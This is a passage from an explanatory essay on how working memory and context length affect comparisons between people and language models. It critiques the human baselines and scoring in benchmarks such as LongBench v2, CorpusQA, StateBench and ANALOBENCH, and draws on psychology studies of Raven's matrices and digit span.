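A follow-up, *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (2026), found that in all 39 models tested, earlier values disrupted recall of later ones more than later values disrupted recall of earlier ones. Humans usually show the opposite pattern. More than 97% of the models' wrong answers gave no sign of uncertainty.

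### Advertised and usable context

Models have often failed well before their context windows were full. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites a 2024 finding by Hsieh and colleagues that only about half of 17 models, all advertised as supporting at least 32,000 tokens, still performed satisfactorily at that length. *ATLAS* (2026), a broader comparison of 26 models, shows that the performance of most declines steadily between 8,000 and 128,000 tokens. Beyond that length, performance differs sharply between models, and for some it collapses.

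The best models have become much better at finding a passage. One demanding test hides eight very similar passages in a long conversation and asks for one of them. In March 2026, *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026) reported scores of 76% for Claude Opus 4.6 at a million tokens, 37% for GPT-5.4 between 512,000 and a million, and 25% for Gemini 3 Pro at a million. The programmer Simon Willison has since reported a score of 96.3% for GPT-6 Astra between 512,000 and a million tokens. Because the passages are so similar, the test also involves some interference. Wang and Sun finished their experiments in May 2025, and the best current models may well resist interference better than the ones they tested.

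### Following a chain of changes

Keeping track of information that changes is harder than finding it. Ai2's *StateBench*, which the Allen Institute for AI released in November 2026, tests this at four levels of difficulty:

| Level | How a value can change | Everyday example | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-trivial | It never changes | A date of birth | Find the value |
| Aperiodic | A new value replaces it | A thermostat setting | Find the latest value |
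| Soluble | A change builds on the current value | The score in a game | Keep a running total |
| General finite | It can take or swap another variable's value | A ball under one of several cups that a magician keeps swapping | Follow every swap |

At the first two levels, the model can look up one entry and ignore the rest, but at the other two, one missed update can make everything after it wrong. To make the levels comparable, the researchers generated a problem at the hardest level and derived the three easier ones from it, keeping the same number of variables and placing changes at the same points in the text.

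The accompanying paper, *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026), reports results for Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. All four did well at the first two levels but fell to chance at the two harder levels once the input reached between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens. Claude Opus 5.5 has a context window of a million tokens, so even 64,000 tokens is less than 7% of it.

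Theory predicts some of this difficulty. Under a standard assumption in complexity theory, a transformer with a fixed number of layers cannot solve the hardest kind of problem at every length in a single pass. A chain of thought can get around this limit, but the leading models still failed even though they can write one.

The wording of a problem also affects scores, at least for smaller models. The researchers presented identical problems as computer code, spreadsheet instructions, people moving between rooms, and in other formats. Some small open models were nearly perfect on the easiest level in one format and close to chance in another. As with the n-back task, a low score can partly reflect how the test presents the problem.

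*LEAPS* (2026) found the same weakness with a different set of problems. It tested 30 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, on inputs of 8,000 to 512,000 tokens. State tracking got worse as inputs got longer, and even the strongest models did not score perfectly. Models with similar recall scores could differ considerably in state tracking.

StateBench problems have at most 16 main variables. At the benchmark's typical 15 to 25 tokens per update, the leading models broke down at lengths of roughly 400 to 4,000 updates. A person could keep a short written table of current values and correct it after each update, which would be tedious but not difficult. The model's huge context window therefore gives it little advantage on these problems, and the person might do better. A model that can write and run a short program could easily solve them, so the result also depends on whether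 the evaluator allows it to do so.

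## Whether working memory counts as part of intelligence

Removing memory load from a comparison makes sense only if memory and reasoning are separate abilities, and in people they are closely connected. Psychologists have mostly studied this connection through *fluid intelligence*, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems without relying much on schooling or experience. If working memory is a large part of fluid intelligence, an evaluator who removes memory load from a reasoning test may also remove some of the reasoning.

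### The correlation in people

People who do well on working memory tests tend to do well on intelligence tests, but two papers from 2005 disagree about how strongly the scores are related. Phillip Ackerman, Margaret Beier and Mary Boyle combined the results of 86 samples and found an average correlation of 0.36, or 0.48 after correcting for measurement error. Squaring a correlation gives the proportion of variation that two measures share, so even the higher figure means they share less than a quarter.

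Michael Kane, David Hambrick and Andrew Conway agreed that working memory and fluid intelligence are distinct, but thought this figure far too low. They reanalysed 14 data sets covering more than 3,100 young adults and found a median correlation of 0.72, meaning the two share about half their variation. Another group of critics estimated the correlation at 0.85, which would mean they share 72%.

Much of the gap comes from what each side correlated. A score on a single memory test also reflects other things, such as ease with numbers or a bad day. Scores on one well-known reasoning test correlated only 0.24 with one working-memory task and 0.32 with another. Kane and colleagues used studies that gave people several tests of each ability and estimated what those tests had in common, which removes the peculiarities of any one test. Their figure is the better estimate of how the abilities are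 related, though the lower figures are a better guide to how well one test score predicts another.

Experiments, unlike correlations, can show that working memory limits reasoning. When 60 people solved reasoning problems while doing a second task, their scores fell if the second task occupied the part of working memory that directs attention. The interference accounted for 15% of the variation in scores.

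### Keeping track of goals in Raven's matrices

The problems in that experiment came from Raven's Progressive Matrices, a classic test of fluid intelligence. Each problem is a three-by-three grid of figures with the bottom right figure missing, and the test-taker chooses the missing figure from eight options. *What One Intelligence Test Measures* (Carpenter, Just and Shell, 1990) describes an easy example. Every row contains a diamond, a triangle and a square, as well as dark, striped and clear lines. The lines run in the same direction within a row but change direction from row to row. Someone who finds all three rules can work out that the missing figure is a square with dark, slanting lines.

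Carpenter and colleagues tracked the eye movements of 12 students who talked aloud while solving 34 of these problems. All of them compared neighbouring figures and found the rules one at a time. The number of rules in a problem, not counting those that keep a feature the same along a row, explained 57% of the variation in error rates between problems. People have to remember which rules they have found and what they still need to explain, but they don't have to remember the figures, because the grid stays in view.

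More rules could make a problem harder for other reasons, so Carpenter and colleagues also tested this kind of record-keeping on a different puzzle. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, and can never put a larger disc on a smaller one. The researchers taught 45 students a standard method so nobody had to discover a strategy. To move four discs, the player first sets the goal of moving the bottom disc. That requires moving the third disc out of the way, which requires moving the second, which requires moving the top one. When the player makes the first move, they are already holding three unfinished goals in memory.

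Errors on this puzzle correlated 0.77 with errors on Raven's matrices, nearly as high as the correlation between two sittings of the Raven test itself. Students with high and low Raven scores made similarly few errors on moves that required no new goals, but their error rates differed on moves that required several. Carelessness or boredom could also produce a high correlation, but it would have caused errors on both kinds of move.

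The researchers expressed their theory as two computer programs. FAIRAVEN solved the matrices about as well as the median student, and BETTERAVEN about as well as one of the best. BETTERAVEN could keep track of more goals and find more abstract rules. On this account, strong reasoners differ from average ones partly in how well they manage goals in memory, but a person could have plenty of memory and still fail to find the rule.

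### Why the correlation may not carry over to models

Abilities that are correlated in people may not be correlated in machines. Tall people tend to have long arms, for example, but an engineer can build a short robot with long arms. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song et al., 2025) makes this point about fluid reasoning, which strongly predicts how people do on other mental tests but need not do so for AI systems.

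The six models that de Langis and colleagues tested far outscored people on operation span but sorted cards no better than chance. A person with such a high span would be very unlikely to fail so badly at finding a simple rule.

A large context window gives a model storage, but Carpenter and colleagues studied control, which includes setting goals, keeping them in order and noticing when one is finished. The human evidence is therefore a good reason to count control as part of intelligence, but a much weaker reason to count the number of tokens a model can store.

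### The student who remembered 82 digits

A person's storage can also grow greatly without any sign that their intelligence has grown. William Chase and Anders Ericsson trained a student, whom they call SF, on the digit span test. SF heard random digits at one per second and repeated them in order. The next string was one digit longer if he was right and one digit shorter if he was wrong. He began with a span of seven. *A Mnemonic System for Digit Span* (Chase and Ericsson, 1979) reports that he reached 70 after 18 months and slightly more than 200 hours of practice. *Skill and Working Memory* (Chase and Ericsson, 1982) gives his best score as 82.

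SF was a good long-distance runner and turned the digits into running times. He remembered 3492 as 3 minutes 49.2 seconds, close to the world record for the mile. When a group of digits made no sense as a time, he might use an age or a date. This alone would have taken him only to about 28 digits, or seven groups of four. To go further, he arranged the groups into larger groups, and those into still larger ones. Another trainee invented an elaborate code of dates and times of day but never organised the groups in advance, and got stuck at about 18 digits.

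After SF had practised for three months, the researchers gave him letters instead of digits, and his span dropped to about six consonants. His groups of digits also stayed small. He almost never rehearsed more than six digits at once, and after some early trouble he never put more than four groups together at any level. Chase and Ericsson concluded that his short-term memory still held only three or four units, and that practice could not increase that capacity. He had learned to put digits into long-term memory quickly and get them back in order. Chao Lu, who set a world record by reciting 67,890 decimals of pi, is a similar case. In *Superior Self-Paced Memorization of Digits in Spite of a Normal Digit Span*, Hu, Ericsson and colleagues traced his skill to how he memorised digits at a self-chosen pace.

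SF's case is weaker evidence for separating working memory from intelligence than it may seem, because if his underlying capacity never changed, there is no reason to expect his reasoning to have changed either. The case does show that a score on a memory test can rise more than tenfold while the capacity behind it stays the same. Whether working memory expands with skill also depends on how it is defined. In 1982, Chase and Ericsson proposed that it does expand, if it includes whatever an expert can retrieve quickly from long-term memory. Researchers similarly disagree about whether a model's context window counts as its working memory.

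Skill can also improve memory, which complicates the correlation between memory and intelligence. Chase and Ericsson note that expert mental calculators usually have digit spans two or three times the normal length, as a side effect of learning to calculate.

### Does training memory improve reasoning?

If working memory limits reasoning, enlarging it should improve reasoning. In 2008, Susanne Jaeggi and colleagues reported that adults who practised a difficult version of the n-back task improved on tests of fluid intelligence. The finding attracted much attention, and companies sold memory training that promised general benefits.

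Later research on working memory training was mostly disappointing. In 2016, Monica Melby-Lervåg, Thomas Redick and Charles Hulme combined 145 comparisons from 87 publications. Training improved performance on memory tasks like the ones people had practised. But when the control group also did some kind of training, the researchers found no convincing evidence of gains in reasoning, reading comprehension or arithmetic. The control group's training matters because people who have spent weeks on a programme may try harder on the final test than people who have done nothing.

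These studies give limited support for separating working memory from intelligence. The trainees may have learned tricks for particular tasks, as SF did, without enlarging the general capacity that correlates with reasoning. If so, the studies show that working memory is hard to increase, but leave open whether increasing it would improve reasoning.

### Ayumu and the untrained students

In 2007, Sana Inoue and Tetsuro Matsuzawa reported that a young chimpanzee named Ayumu had beaten university students at a memory test. Ayumu had learned the order of the numerals from 1 to 9. In the hardest version of the test, five numerals appeared scattered across a touchscreen for 210 milliseconds, too short for the eyes to move around it. White squares then covered the numerals, and Ayumu had to touch the squares in ascending order. He was right about 80% of the time, and the students about 40%.

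One test-taker can beat another on a memory test and still be the weaker thinker, at least when they belong to different species. Ayumu beat the students on such a test, but few people would conclude that he was better at reasoning.

But the contest wasn't a fair test of memory either, because Ayumu had practised far more than the students. Alan Silberberg and David Kearns (2009) gave two people extended practice, and their accuracy rose to match his. Peter Cook and Margaret Wilson (2010) also found that people did as well or better after practice. The first human baseline measured how well people did an unfamiliar task with little preparation. A comparison between people and a language model can be unfair in the same way if the model has trained on thousands of similar problems and the people are seeing the format for the first time.

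### Memory as a nuisance

Evaluators can treat a memory advantage in three ways, one of which is to remove it. Millière and Rathkopf come close to this position when they class the lack of pen and paper as an auxiliary demand on someone doing arithmetic. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind framework, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) make a related argument that if an AI system can search the internet during a test of its memory for historical events, the test measures how well it searches. Similarly, a logic puzzle with sixty premises read aloud largely tests whether people can remember the premises.

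Evaluators can reasonably treat storage as a nuisance, provided that the test leaves control to the test-taker. A person with a pencil can store information on paper but still has to decide what is worth writing down, when to look at it again and what to do with it. Removing every demand on memory would spoil a test such as Raven's matrices, where keeping track of goals seems to be part of reasoning well, because the evaluator would have to tell people what to look for next.

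### Memory as a component of its own

An evaluator can measure memory separately instead of removing it. Hendrycks and colleagues define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches or exceeds the mental range and skill of a well-educated adult. They divide that range into ten components, drawn from a leading theory of human intelligence, each worth 10% of the total score. Working memory is one of the ten, and its 10% consists of 2% for text, 2% for sound, 4% for images and video, and 2% for combinations of these.

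The text items are very short. One asks the system to start with the list 10, 20, 30, add 40 and reverse the result. GPT-4, from 2023, already earned the full 2% for these items, so GPT-5 could gain nothing there from its larger context window. GPT-5 did gain a point for reading long documents, but that point counts toward another component. A window of a million tokens therefore can't raise the total by much, however far it exceeds human memory. GPT-5's overall score of 57%, from 2025, is now out of date, but the same cap applies to newer models.

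Both models scored zero on another component, long-term memory storage, which requires a system to retain what it learns from one day to the next. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that developers use very long contexts to make up for this gap, for example by loading an entire codebase. The researchers call such workarounds "capability contortions". Long contexts are expensive and can overload a model's attention, and the approach fails on tasks that accumulate information over days or weeks.

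In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) objects to weighting every component equally. A system that scored 90% on speed would earn nine points for it, even if it retained nothing between sessions and relied on its context window "to fake persistence". Hendrycks and colleagues accept much of this. They note that a system could score 90% overall and still have a form of amnesia, and they recommend publishing each component's score alongside the total.

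Burnell and colleagues also divide intelligence into ten parts, but they list working memory under executive functions, with planning and mental flexibility. They define it as the ability to manipulate information internally for a purpose, such as doing intermediate calculations, and they classify keeping track of information over time as memory. They don't require a system to have separate short-term and long-term stores, because that distinction may be specific to human brains. They would count repeating fifty digits mainly as memory and reversing fifteen mainly as executive function, while Hendrycks and colleagues count both as working memory. Burnell and colleagues' scheme fits language models better, since models can be excellent at repeating digits but poor at reversing them.

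The DeepMind framework doesn't produce an overall score. For each faculty, evaluators work out what percentage of people the system outperforms, using a representative sample of adults who have at least finished upper secondary school. Those people should get the same instructions and external tools as the system. A context window isn't an external tool, so under a literal reading of this rule, people could be barred from using even a pencil.

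Scoring memory separately also does not correct the reasoning score. If the reasoning items demand a lot of memory, a model with a large context window gets credit for its memory in both scores. Burnell and colleagues ask for tasks that isolate each faculty, and recognise that a reasoning score may mislead if the tasks do not. Evaluators who score memory separately therefore still have to minimise the memory demands of their other tests.

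### Only the outcome matters

For some purposes, why a system succeeds doesn't matter. If an AI agent finds a dangerous flaw in a program because it can keep the whole program in its context window, the flaw is as dangerous as one found through better reasoning. An employer deciding whether to buy a system may likewise care about the finished work and not how the system produced it.

Burnell and colleagues support testing of this kind before deployment, alongside their cognitive tests. They also prefer to evaluate a whole system with its built-in tools, partly because outsiders often can't separate the model from the rest. They admit that this is odd in the same way as deciding that a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator. Hendrycks and colleagues leave economic measurement to others. They note that an AI able to attack critical infrastructure, or one that makes human labour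 uneconomic, could arrive before or after AGI as they define it. A system might therefore have very large effects while reasoning worse than people in some respects.

Even a forecaster who is interested only in outcomes has a practical reason to find out how much of a model's performance came from memory, because knowing why it succeeded helps predict whether it will succeed again. A model may do a two-hour task well because all the relevant material fits in its context window, but do badly on a three-week project that produces more material than the window can hold. The forecaster could not foresee this from the two-hour result alone.

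### One score, several claims

In a hypothetical exam on the tax code of an invented country, people study the code for a day and then answer forty questions from memory, while a model answers the same questions with all 300 pages in its context window. The people average 55% and the model scores 90%.

Someone claiming that the model is better at legal reasoning would need a second exam in which people could consult the legal code. If people's average rose to 88%, access to the text would account for nearly all of the original gap. Someone profiling the model's abilities could keep the first result, but would have to record it mainly under memory and use the open-book exam to measure reasoning.

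A tax office that wants to automate its helpline can count the model's memory in full, because knowing the tax code is part of the job. But its staff answer questions with the code on their screens, so 55% is the wrong figure for them too. The office should compare the model with staff at their desks, including on speed and cost. A government worried that the model could find thousands of loopholes needs to know how many it finds and whether anyone can close them in time, and may not need a human average for that.

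## Long-document tests that people have no time to read

People had a day to study 300 pages in the invented tax exam, but in some real tests they spend a few minutes on a text as long as a novel, and their score becomes the human baseline. *LongBench v2* (Bai, Tu and colleagues, 2024) reported that human experts scored 53.7% on a test of long documents, against 57.7% for OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model. That model is now obsolete, but developers still publish scores on the test alongside the human score from 2024.

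### How the experts took the test

LongBench v2 has 503 multiple-choice questions with four options each, so guessing gets about 25% right. Each question comes with one or more documents, such as a novel, a set of government reports, a user manual or the code of a large program. The median length is 54,000 words and the average is 104,000.

Bai and colleagues recruited 97 people, most of them aged 20 to 26 and nearly all from universities, to supply documents they had read or used and write questions about them. The researchers selected 24 of these people as "experts", based on their subject and year of study. An expert downloaded the files, started a timer and tried to answer someone else's question, and could use a search function. After 15 minutes, experts who were still stuck could click "I don't know the answer", which they did on 8% of the questions.

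At 240 words a minute, the median text takes 225 minutes to read. Marc Brysbaert's 2019 review of reading research put the average speed for English non-fiction at 238. In 15 minutes a person can read 3,600 words, or about 7% of the median text. The test has no document shorter than 8,192 words, which takes 34 minutes at this speed, so nobody could finish even the shortest text in 15 minutes. The experts may well have read more slowly, since the project was run from Beijing and English was probably a second language for many of them.

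The median text fits within the model's context window of 128,000 tokens, which holds roughly 77,000 to 102,000 words. But 108 questions, about a fifth of the test, came with more than 128,000 words. For those, the researchers cut out the middle of the text until the rest fitted, so the model was missing part of the material too.

### What a search function changes

The experts could search the text instead of reading from page one until time ran out, which makes the 7% figure less damning. How much searching helped depended on the question. The table lists some of the test's 20 question types, with the reading time at 240 words a minute.

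| Kind of question | Median words | Time to read it all | Experts' median time | Experts' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing academic papers | 27,000 | 1.9 hours | 6.1 min | 22% |
| A single legal document | 15,000 | 1.0 hour | 13.1 min | 53% |
| Solving a detective novel | 70,000 | 4.9 hours | 9.3 min | 64% |
| Putting events of a novel in order | 96,000 | 6.7 hours | 9.4 min | 75% |
| Translating with a vocabulary book | 132,000 | 9.2 hours | 5.4 min | 75% |
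| A user's chat history | 77,000 | 5.3 hours | 6.5 min | 89% |

Document length is a poor measure of memory load for a person who can search the text. The experts did well on some of the longest texts. To put four events from a novel in order, a person can search for each event and see which comes first. Someone who needs ten words from a 132,000-word vocabulary book can look them up without reading the rest. But no search term leads to the answer when the task is to compare the methods in two papers, and the experts did slightly worse than guessing on that task, even though the texts were a fifth as long.

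It was also a poor guide to the models' difficulties. Bai and colleagues ran another version in which software picked out the passages most similar to the question and gave the model only those. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B scored 4.1 points higher with 32,000 tokens of selected passages than with its full 128,000-token window. GPT-4o did better with the full window, but by only 0.6 points. If a good search gave these models nearly everything the whole text did, a large context window can't have helped much on this test in 2024.

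Later researchers have put models in a position more like the experts'. *Self-Programmed Execution for Language-Model Agents* (2026) gave agents running on GPT-5.4 each *LongBench v2* document as a file on disk, which they had to look through with tools. OpenAI's Codex tool never needed more than five minutes for any of the first 200 questions.

### Why the experts stopped early

Bai and colleagues describe the human score as accuracy "under a 15-minute time constraint", but the 15 minutes were not a cut-off, and most experts took less time than that. Their median time ranged from 5.3 to 13.1 minutes, depending on the kind of question. They answered 54% of the questions correctly, gave up on 8% and picked a wrong option on the other 38%, so most of their failures were mistakes made before the 15 minutes were up.

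Some of the experts presumably thought they had found the answer. They also had a reason to hurry, because they earned 25 yuan per question however long it took. Someone who read the median text in full would have earned less than 7 yuan an hour, or about one US dollar. The researchers made random checks and could withhold all of a reviewer's pay for careless work, but such checks catch blind guessing more easily than skimming.

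More time would probably have raised the score, since the researchers' definition of hard questions implies that 78 of the experts' 270 correct answers took longer than ten minutes. Nobody measured how well the same experts would have done with an afternoon for each question.

### Filters that push in both directions

Every question in the final test passed two filters. First, three fairly weak models tried it, and if all three answered correctly, the writer had to make it harder. Then an expert tried it, and if the expert answered correctly within three minutes, the question also went back to the writer.

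The second filter artificially lowers the human score. Suppose experts guess quickly on 100 questions and get 25 right. Those 25 questions go back to their writers, while the 75 wrong answers stay in the data. The recorded accuracy of quick guessing is then zero instead of 25%. This may be why the experts scored below chance on comparing academic papers.

Of every 100 questions that reached the experts, 7 went back for being too easy and 8 for other faults. The experts answered 53.7% of the remaining 85 correctly, or about 46. Counting the 7 easy ones as correct gives 53 out of 92, or about 57%, which is almost the same as o1-preview's score. This rough estimate doesn't prove a tie, because the model would probably have gained from the easy questions too, but it shows that a routine quality rule can move a human baseline by about as much as the usually quoted gap between the experts and the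 model.

The first filter lowers the models' scores, though unequally. GPT-4o mini, one of the three models used as a filter, scored 29% on the finished test. The much stronger o1-preview was not used in the filtering, so its score should have dropped less. The experts' attempts, by contrast, were used both to decide which questions to reject and to calculate the human baseline.

The payment scheme also rewarded writers for finding long texts that others could not deal with quickly. They earned 100 yuan for an accepted question, up to 50 more for a long document, and another 50 if at least two of the three models failed and the expert could not solve the question within ten minutes.

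The division into easy and hard questions doesn't help compare people with models. According to a note on the official *LongBench v2* leaderboard, the easy set contains only questions that people answered correctly within ten minutes. Experts scored 100% on the easy questions and 25% on the hard ones, while o1-preview scored 67% and 52%. Because of how the easy set was chosen, the drop in the experts' scores doesn't show that people do much worse when reasoning gets difficult.

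The model's lead over people did not grow with text length, as it should have if the volume of text had been holding people back. The model led by 15 points on texts under 32,000 words, trailed by 6 on medium ones and led by 4 on those over 128,000. But Bai and colleagues warn that the kinds of question differ a good deal from one length to another, so these results can't show whether volume held people back.

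The overall four-point lead amounts to 20 questions, and with one attempt per question it could easily be due to chance. It shrinks to 2.2 points if "I don't know" is given the 25% expected from a guess. The 53.7% measures how well students and recent graduates do in several minutes with a search function, on questions selected partly because someone like them had failed to answer quickly. It is weak evidence of how well they reason about a text they have read.

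### Scores since 2024

The top entry on the official leaderboard, from 2025, is Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with 63.3%. In February 2026, Qwen, Alibaba's model developer, published newer scores of 68.2% for Gemini 3 Pro, 64.4% for Claude Opus 4.5, 63.2% for its own Qwen3.5 and 54.5% for GPT-5.2. In August, *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) gave scores of 64.6% for Qwen3.5, 63.8% for GLM-5.1 and 62.2% for A.X K2, all of which have downloadable weights.

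Scores on *LongBench v2* have risen slowly, even though the largest context windows became standard over the same period. Gemini 3 Pro can hold about eight times as much text as o1-preview could, but scored only about ten points higher. GPT-5.2 scored below o1-preview, a ranking that is hard to believe and may come from differences in how the developers ran the test. The test is also supposed to be entirely in English, but the developers of A.X K2 found Chinese characters in 87 of the 503 items, and removing those items lifted their model from third place to second.

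A newer test, *LongBench Pro* (2026), has 1,500 items in English and Chinese. Language models draft the questions, and the four difficulty levels are based on how well models do. Difficulty no longer depends on human speed, but "hard" now means hard for models. Comparing people with models on the hardest level would therefore favor people, just as the old definition of difficulty favored models.

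### CorpusQA and the 90-minute limit

A person can answer some LongBench v2 questions by finding the right page, but each answer in *CorpusQA* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) depends on every document in a large collection. A typical question asks which companies reported higher basic than diluted earnings per share, so the test-taker has to find and compare both figures in every company's report.

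Writing reliable answers to such questions by hand would be tedious, so the researchers computed them. Three language models extracted the key facts from each document, and the researchers kept a fact only if a clear majority of the extractions agreed. They put the facts in a table with one row per company or university. Another model translated each question into a database query, which was run on the table to get the answer. The models being tested were given only the original documents, not the table.

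Lu and colleagues call the resulting answers 100% accurate, which is a little too strong. They checked 2,000 extracted records by hand and found very few disagreements, and a second check found that the models were right in every case. But a database will still run a mistranslated question, and the answer it returns may be wrong. Still, the method produces the same kind of questions at any length, with about the same mix of easy, medium and hard ones.

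For the human comparison, the researchers gave one expert 12 questions at each of four lengths, with a limit of 90 minutes per question. They compared the expert with Qwen3-30B, a fairly small model, and with an agent built on it. The agent read the collection in pieces and revised its fixed-size notes after each piece.

| Size of collection, in tokens | Expert | Model alone | Agent with notes |
|---|---|---|---|
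| 128,000 | 75.0% (18 min) | 66.7% (2 min) | 50.0% (1 min) |
| 1 million | 50.0% (32 min) | 20.0% (121 min) | 33.3% (70 min) |
| 4 million | 0% (no answers in time) | Too long to process | 25.0% (324 min) |
| 10 million | 0% (no answers in time) | Too long to process | 16.7% (789 min) |

At 128,000 tokens the expert's lead was a single question, nine right against eight. At a million the expert was further ahead, and was also faster. The agent's wins at the two largest sizes consist of three correct answers and two. (The figure of 20.0% is impossible on 12 questions, so either that score or the number of questions must be wrong.)

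Lu and colleagues conclude that the test "rapidly exceeds human cognitive limits, validating its difficulty". The expert's scores of zero don't support this. The collections labelled 4 million tokens average 3.7 million, or roughly 2.2 to 3 million words. Reading that much would take more than 150 hours, so a person could read at most 1% of it in 90 minutes. Searching would also take too long, because the relevant figures are spread over all the documents. If a collection holds 300 financial reports and finding the two figures in each takes one minute, the job takes five hours, even for someone who finds every step easy.

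The same person answered three-quarters of such questions when the collection was small. The mix of difficulty hardly changes between sizes, so the fall to zero must be mostly due to the amount of material. Failing to get through that much material in the time allowed doesn't show that the person has reached a cognitive limit.

The time limit also applied only to the expert. The agent averaged five and a half hours per question at 4 million tokens and over thirteen hours at 10 million, so under the same limit it too would have run out of time on most or all of these questions. Even at a million tokens, the model alone averaged two hours.

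The agent won because it was allowed to keep working, not because it had a larger memory. It never had the whole collection in view and worked from short notes, as a person with a notepad would. The expert lost because of reading time, one of the sources of memory load described earlier.

Models stronger than Qwen3-30B also did much worse as the collections grew. On the full set of questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 80% at 128,000 tokens to 51% at a million, and MiniMax-M1 fell from 71% to 12%, although both accept a million tokens. Working as an agent with notes, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 68%, 45%, 22% and 11% at the four sizes. When it received only passages selected by a search, its score fell to 17% at a million tokens and almost to zero beyond that, sometimes because the search returned fewer passages than there were documents.

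The models date from 2025, and the agents were simple. Even so, the drops in score are better evidence of difficulty than the expert's zeros, because Gemini had the full text at a million tokens and still got half the questions wrong. The test is useful as it stands to an investment bank that needs to go through 300 reports, and a machine that gets 25% right is not yet much use there. The test doesn't support the claim that machines can reason where people cannot, because the person never got to the reasoning.

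### Longer stories that favoured people

Adding text does not always favour the model. *ANALOBENCH* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models and people could recognise analogies between stories. The test-taker sees one story and picks the best match from four others. For instance, "You can't pour from an empty cup" matches "A fallen tree cannot provide shade" because in both, something that used to provide for others no longer can. The researchers wrote the stories as single sentences, then had GPT-4 expand them into versions of about 10 and 30 sentences, which were meant to add detail but keep the analogy intact.

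| Length of each story | People | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Claude 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 sentence | 96% | 89% | 65% | 68% |
| 10 sentences | 73% | 67% | 46% | 30% |
| 30 sentences | 73% | 61% | 31% | 26% |

Five stories of 30 sentences come to less than 3,000 tokens, which fits in the context window of all of these models and takes a person under ten minutes to read. The human lead still grew as the stories got longer. Claude 2's score fell from respectable to chance level. People did worse at 10 sentences than at 1 but no worse after that, and some said they found the longest versions easier than the middle ones because the extra detail helped them tell the options apart.

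It is uncertain how much people's lead over GPT-4 grew with length. The scores above put it at 7 points for single sentences and 13 for the longest stories, but the introduction to *ANALOBENCH* gives 29 for the longest stories. GPT-4 scored only 23% on the longest stories that people had matched correctly. The human scores are based on 50 questions at each of the two shorter lengths and only 30 at the longest. Three people answered the questions and discussed their disagreements, which is a stronger baseline than one person working alone. Expanding the sentences into stories may also have made some of the analogies less clear, since all three people agreed on 94% of the single-sentence questions but on only about 70% of the longer ones.

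In a second task, the test-taker had to find the ten best matches among 200 stories. In the longest version, the stories filled 110,000 tokens, which takes a person about five hours to read. GPT-4 and Claude 2 did little better than chance. Ye and colleagues published no human score for this task because it required too much reading and would have been too expensive. Omitting the score was better than setting a time limit and reporting that people failed, which could have misled readers.

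### A language from one grammar book

Kalamang is a language of eastern Indonesia with fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence online, so a model is unlikely to have learned it in training. *A Benchmark for Learning to Translate a New Language from One Grammar Book* (Garrett Tanzer and colleagues, 2024) tests how well models translate new sentences when given a linguist's grammar of Kalamang, a word list and a small set of translated sentences. For the human baseline, Tanzer, who had some training in linguistics but no knowledge of related languages, learned Kalamang from the same materials.

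They scored the translations with chrF, which measures on a scale of 0 to 100 how many short sequences of letters a translation shares with a reference translation. The best model, Claude 2, reached 44.7 into English and 45.8 into Kalamang. Tanzer reached 51.6 and 57.0. The human baseline is limited to one person, but that person had studied the book. Later in 2024, Google reported that Gemini 1.5 Pro, whose context window could hold all the materials at once, translated into Kalamang about as well as the human learner.

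In *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?* (2024), Seth Aycock and colleagues tested whether the model had learned the book's rules and applied them, which would be an impressive piece of reasoning over a long text. They separated the book's explanations, such as how the language marks possession, from its many translated example sentences, and gave models one part or the other. Almost all of the improvement in translation came from the example sentences, though grammatical information did help with other tasks, such as judging whether a sentence was well formed.

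So the model had room for the whole book and benefited from the examples, which work like a phrase book. Using them is closer to looking things up than to learning grammar, and it resembles what the experts in *LongBench v2* did when they translated Kalamang and Zhuang sentences in five minutes with a vocabulary book open. To test whether a model can learn rules from a text, an evaluator would have to use sentences that the examples don't help with. The evaluator could then give a human learner a few relevant pages of explanation instead of the whole book.

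## Giving people the same access to the material as the model

To test whether memory limited people's performance, an evaluator can let them keep the text in view, search it, take notes, practise beforehand and work for as long as they need. Experiments with some of these measures show that they can change human scores a great deal, though keeping the text on screen does little for people who have lost track of their own intermediate steps.

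### The same pictures under four conditions

*HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much access can change a human baseline on questions about pictures. The study took 960 questions from ten published tests, cut each down to two possible answers and gave them to 120 people. People saw the picture either for 80 milliseconds or for as long as they liked, and the question appeared either before the picture or only afterwards. The picture always disappeared before people answered, so those who saw the question afterwards had to remember the whole scene, while those who saw it first could look for the answer and remember only that.

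People scored 67% when they got a glimpse of the material and saw the question afterwards, and 81% when they saw the question first and had no time limit. Thirteen of the 20 models beat people in the first condition, but only six beat them in the second.

Much of that difference comes from seeing rather than remembering. Comparing only people who had unlimited viewing time isolates memory better. Those who knew the question scored 81%, and those who didn't scored 76%. Even that five-point gap isn't all due to memory, since people who know the question also know where to look.

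The best conditions still didn't give people everything the models had. Three of the ten tests involve small details in large pictures, and people saw every picture at a fixed size, at most 6.7 inches wide, and couldn't zoom in. Those three tests made up 30% of the questions, but 76% of the ones that the stronger models got right and most people got wrong. On one of them, V\*, people scored 61% even with unlimited time and only two options. The V\* paper reported a human score of 99%. The two scores come from different sets of questions, but a gap that large probably has more to do with the display than with people's reasoning.

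### Nested beliefs, with and without the story

In *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks*, Street, Siy and colleagues (2026) controlled for memory in a reading test. Theory of mind is the ability to work out what others think and feel. It is higher-order when the thoughts are nested, as in "I think that you believe that she knows". The order is the number of mental states, counting the reader's own. A sixth-order statement therefore describes five mental states besides the reader's, as in "Anna thinks that Ben hopes that Carla knows that Dev fears that Ella wants to leave".

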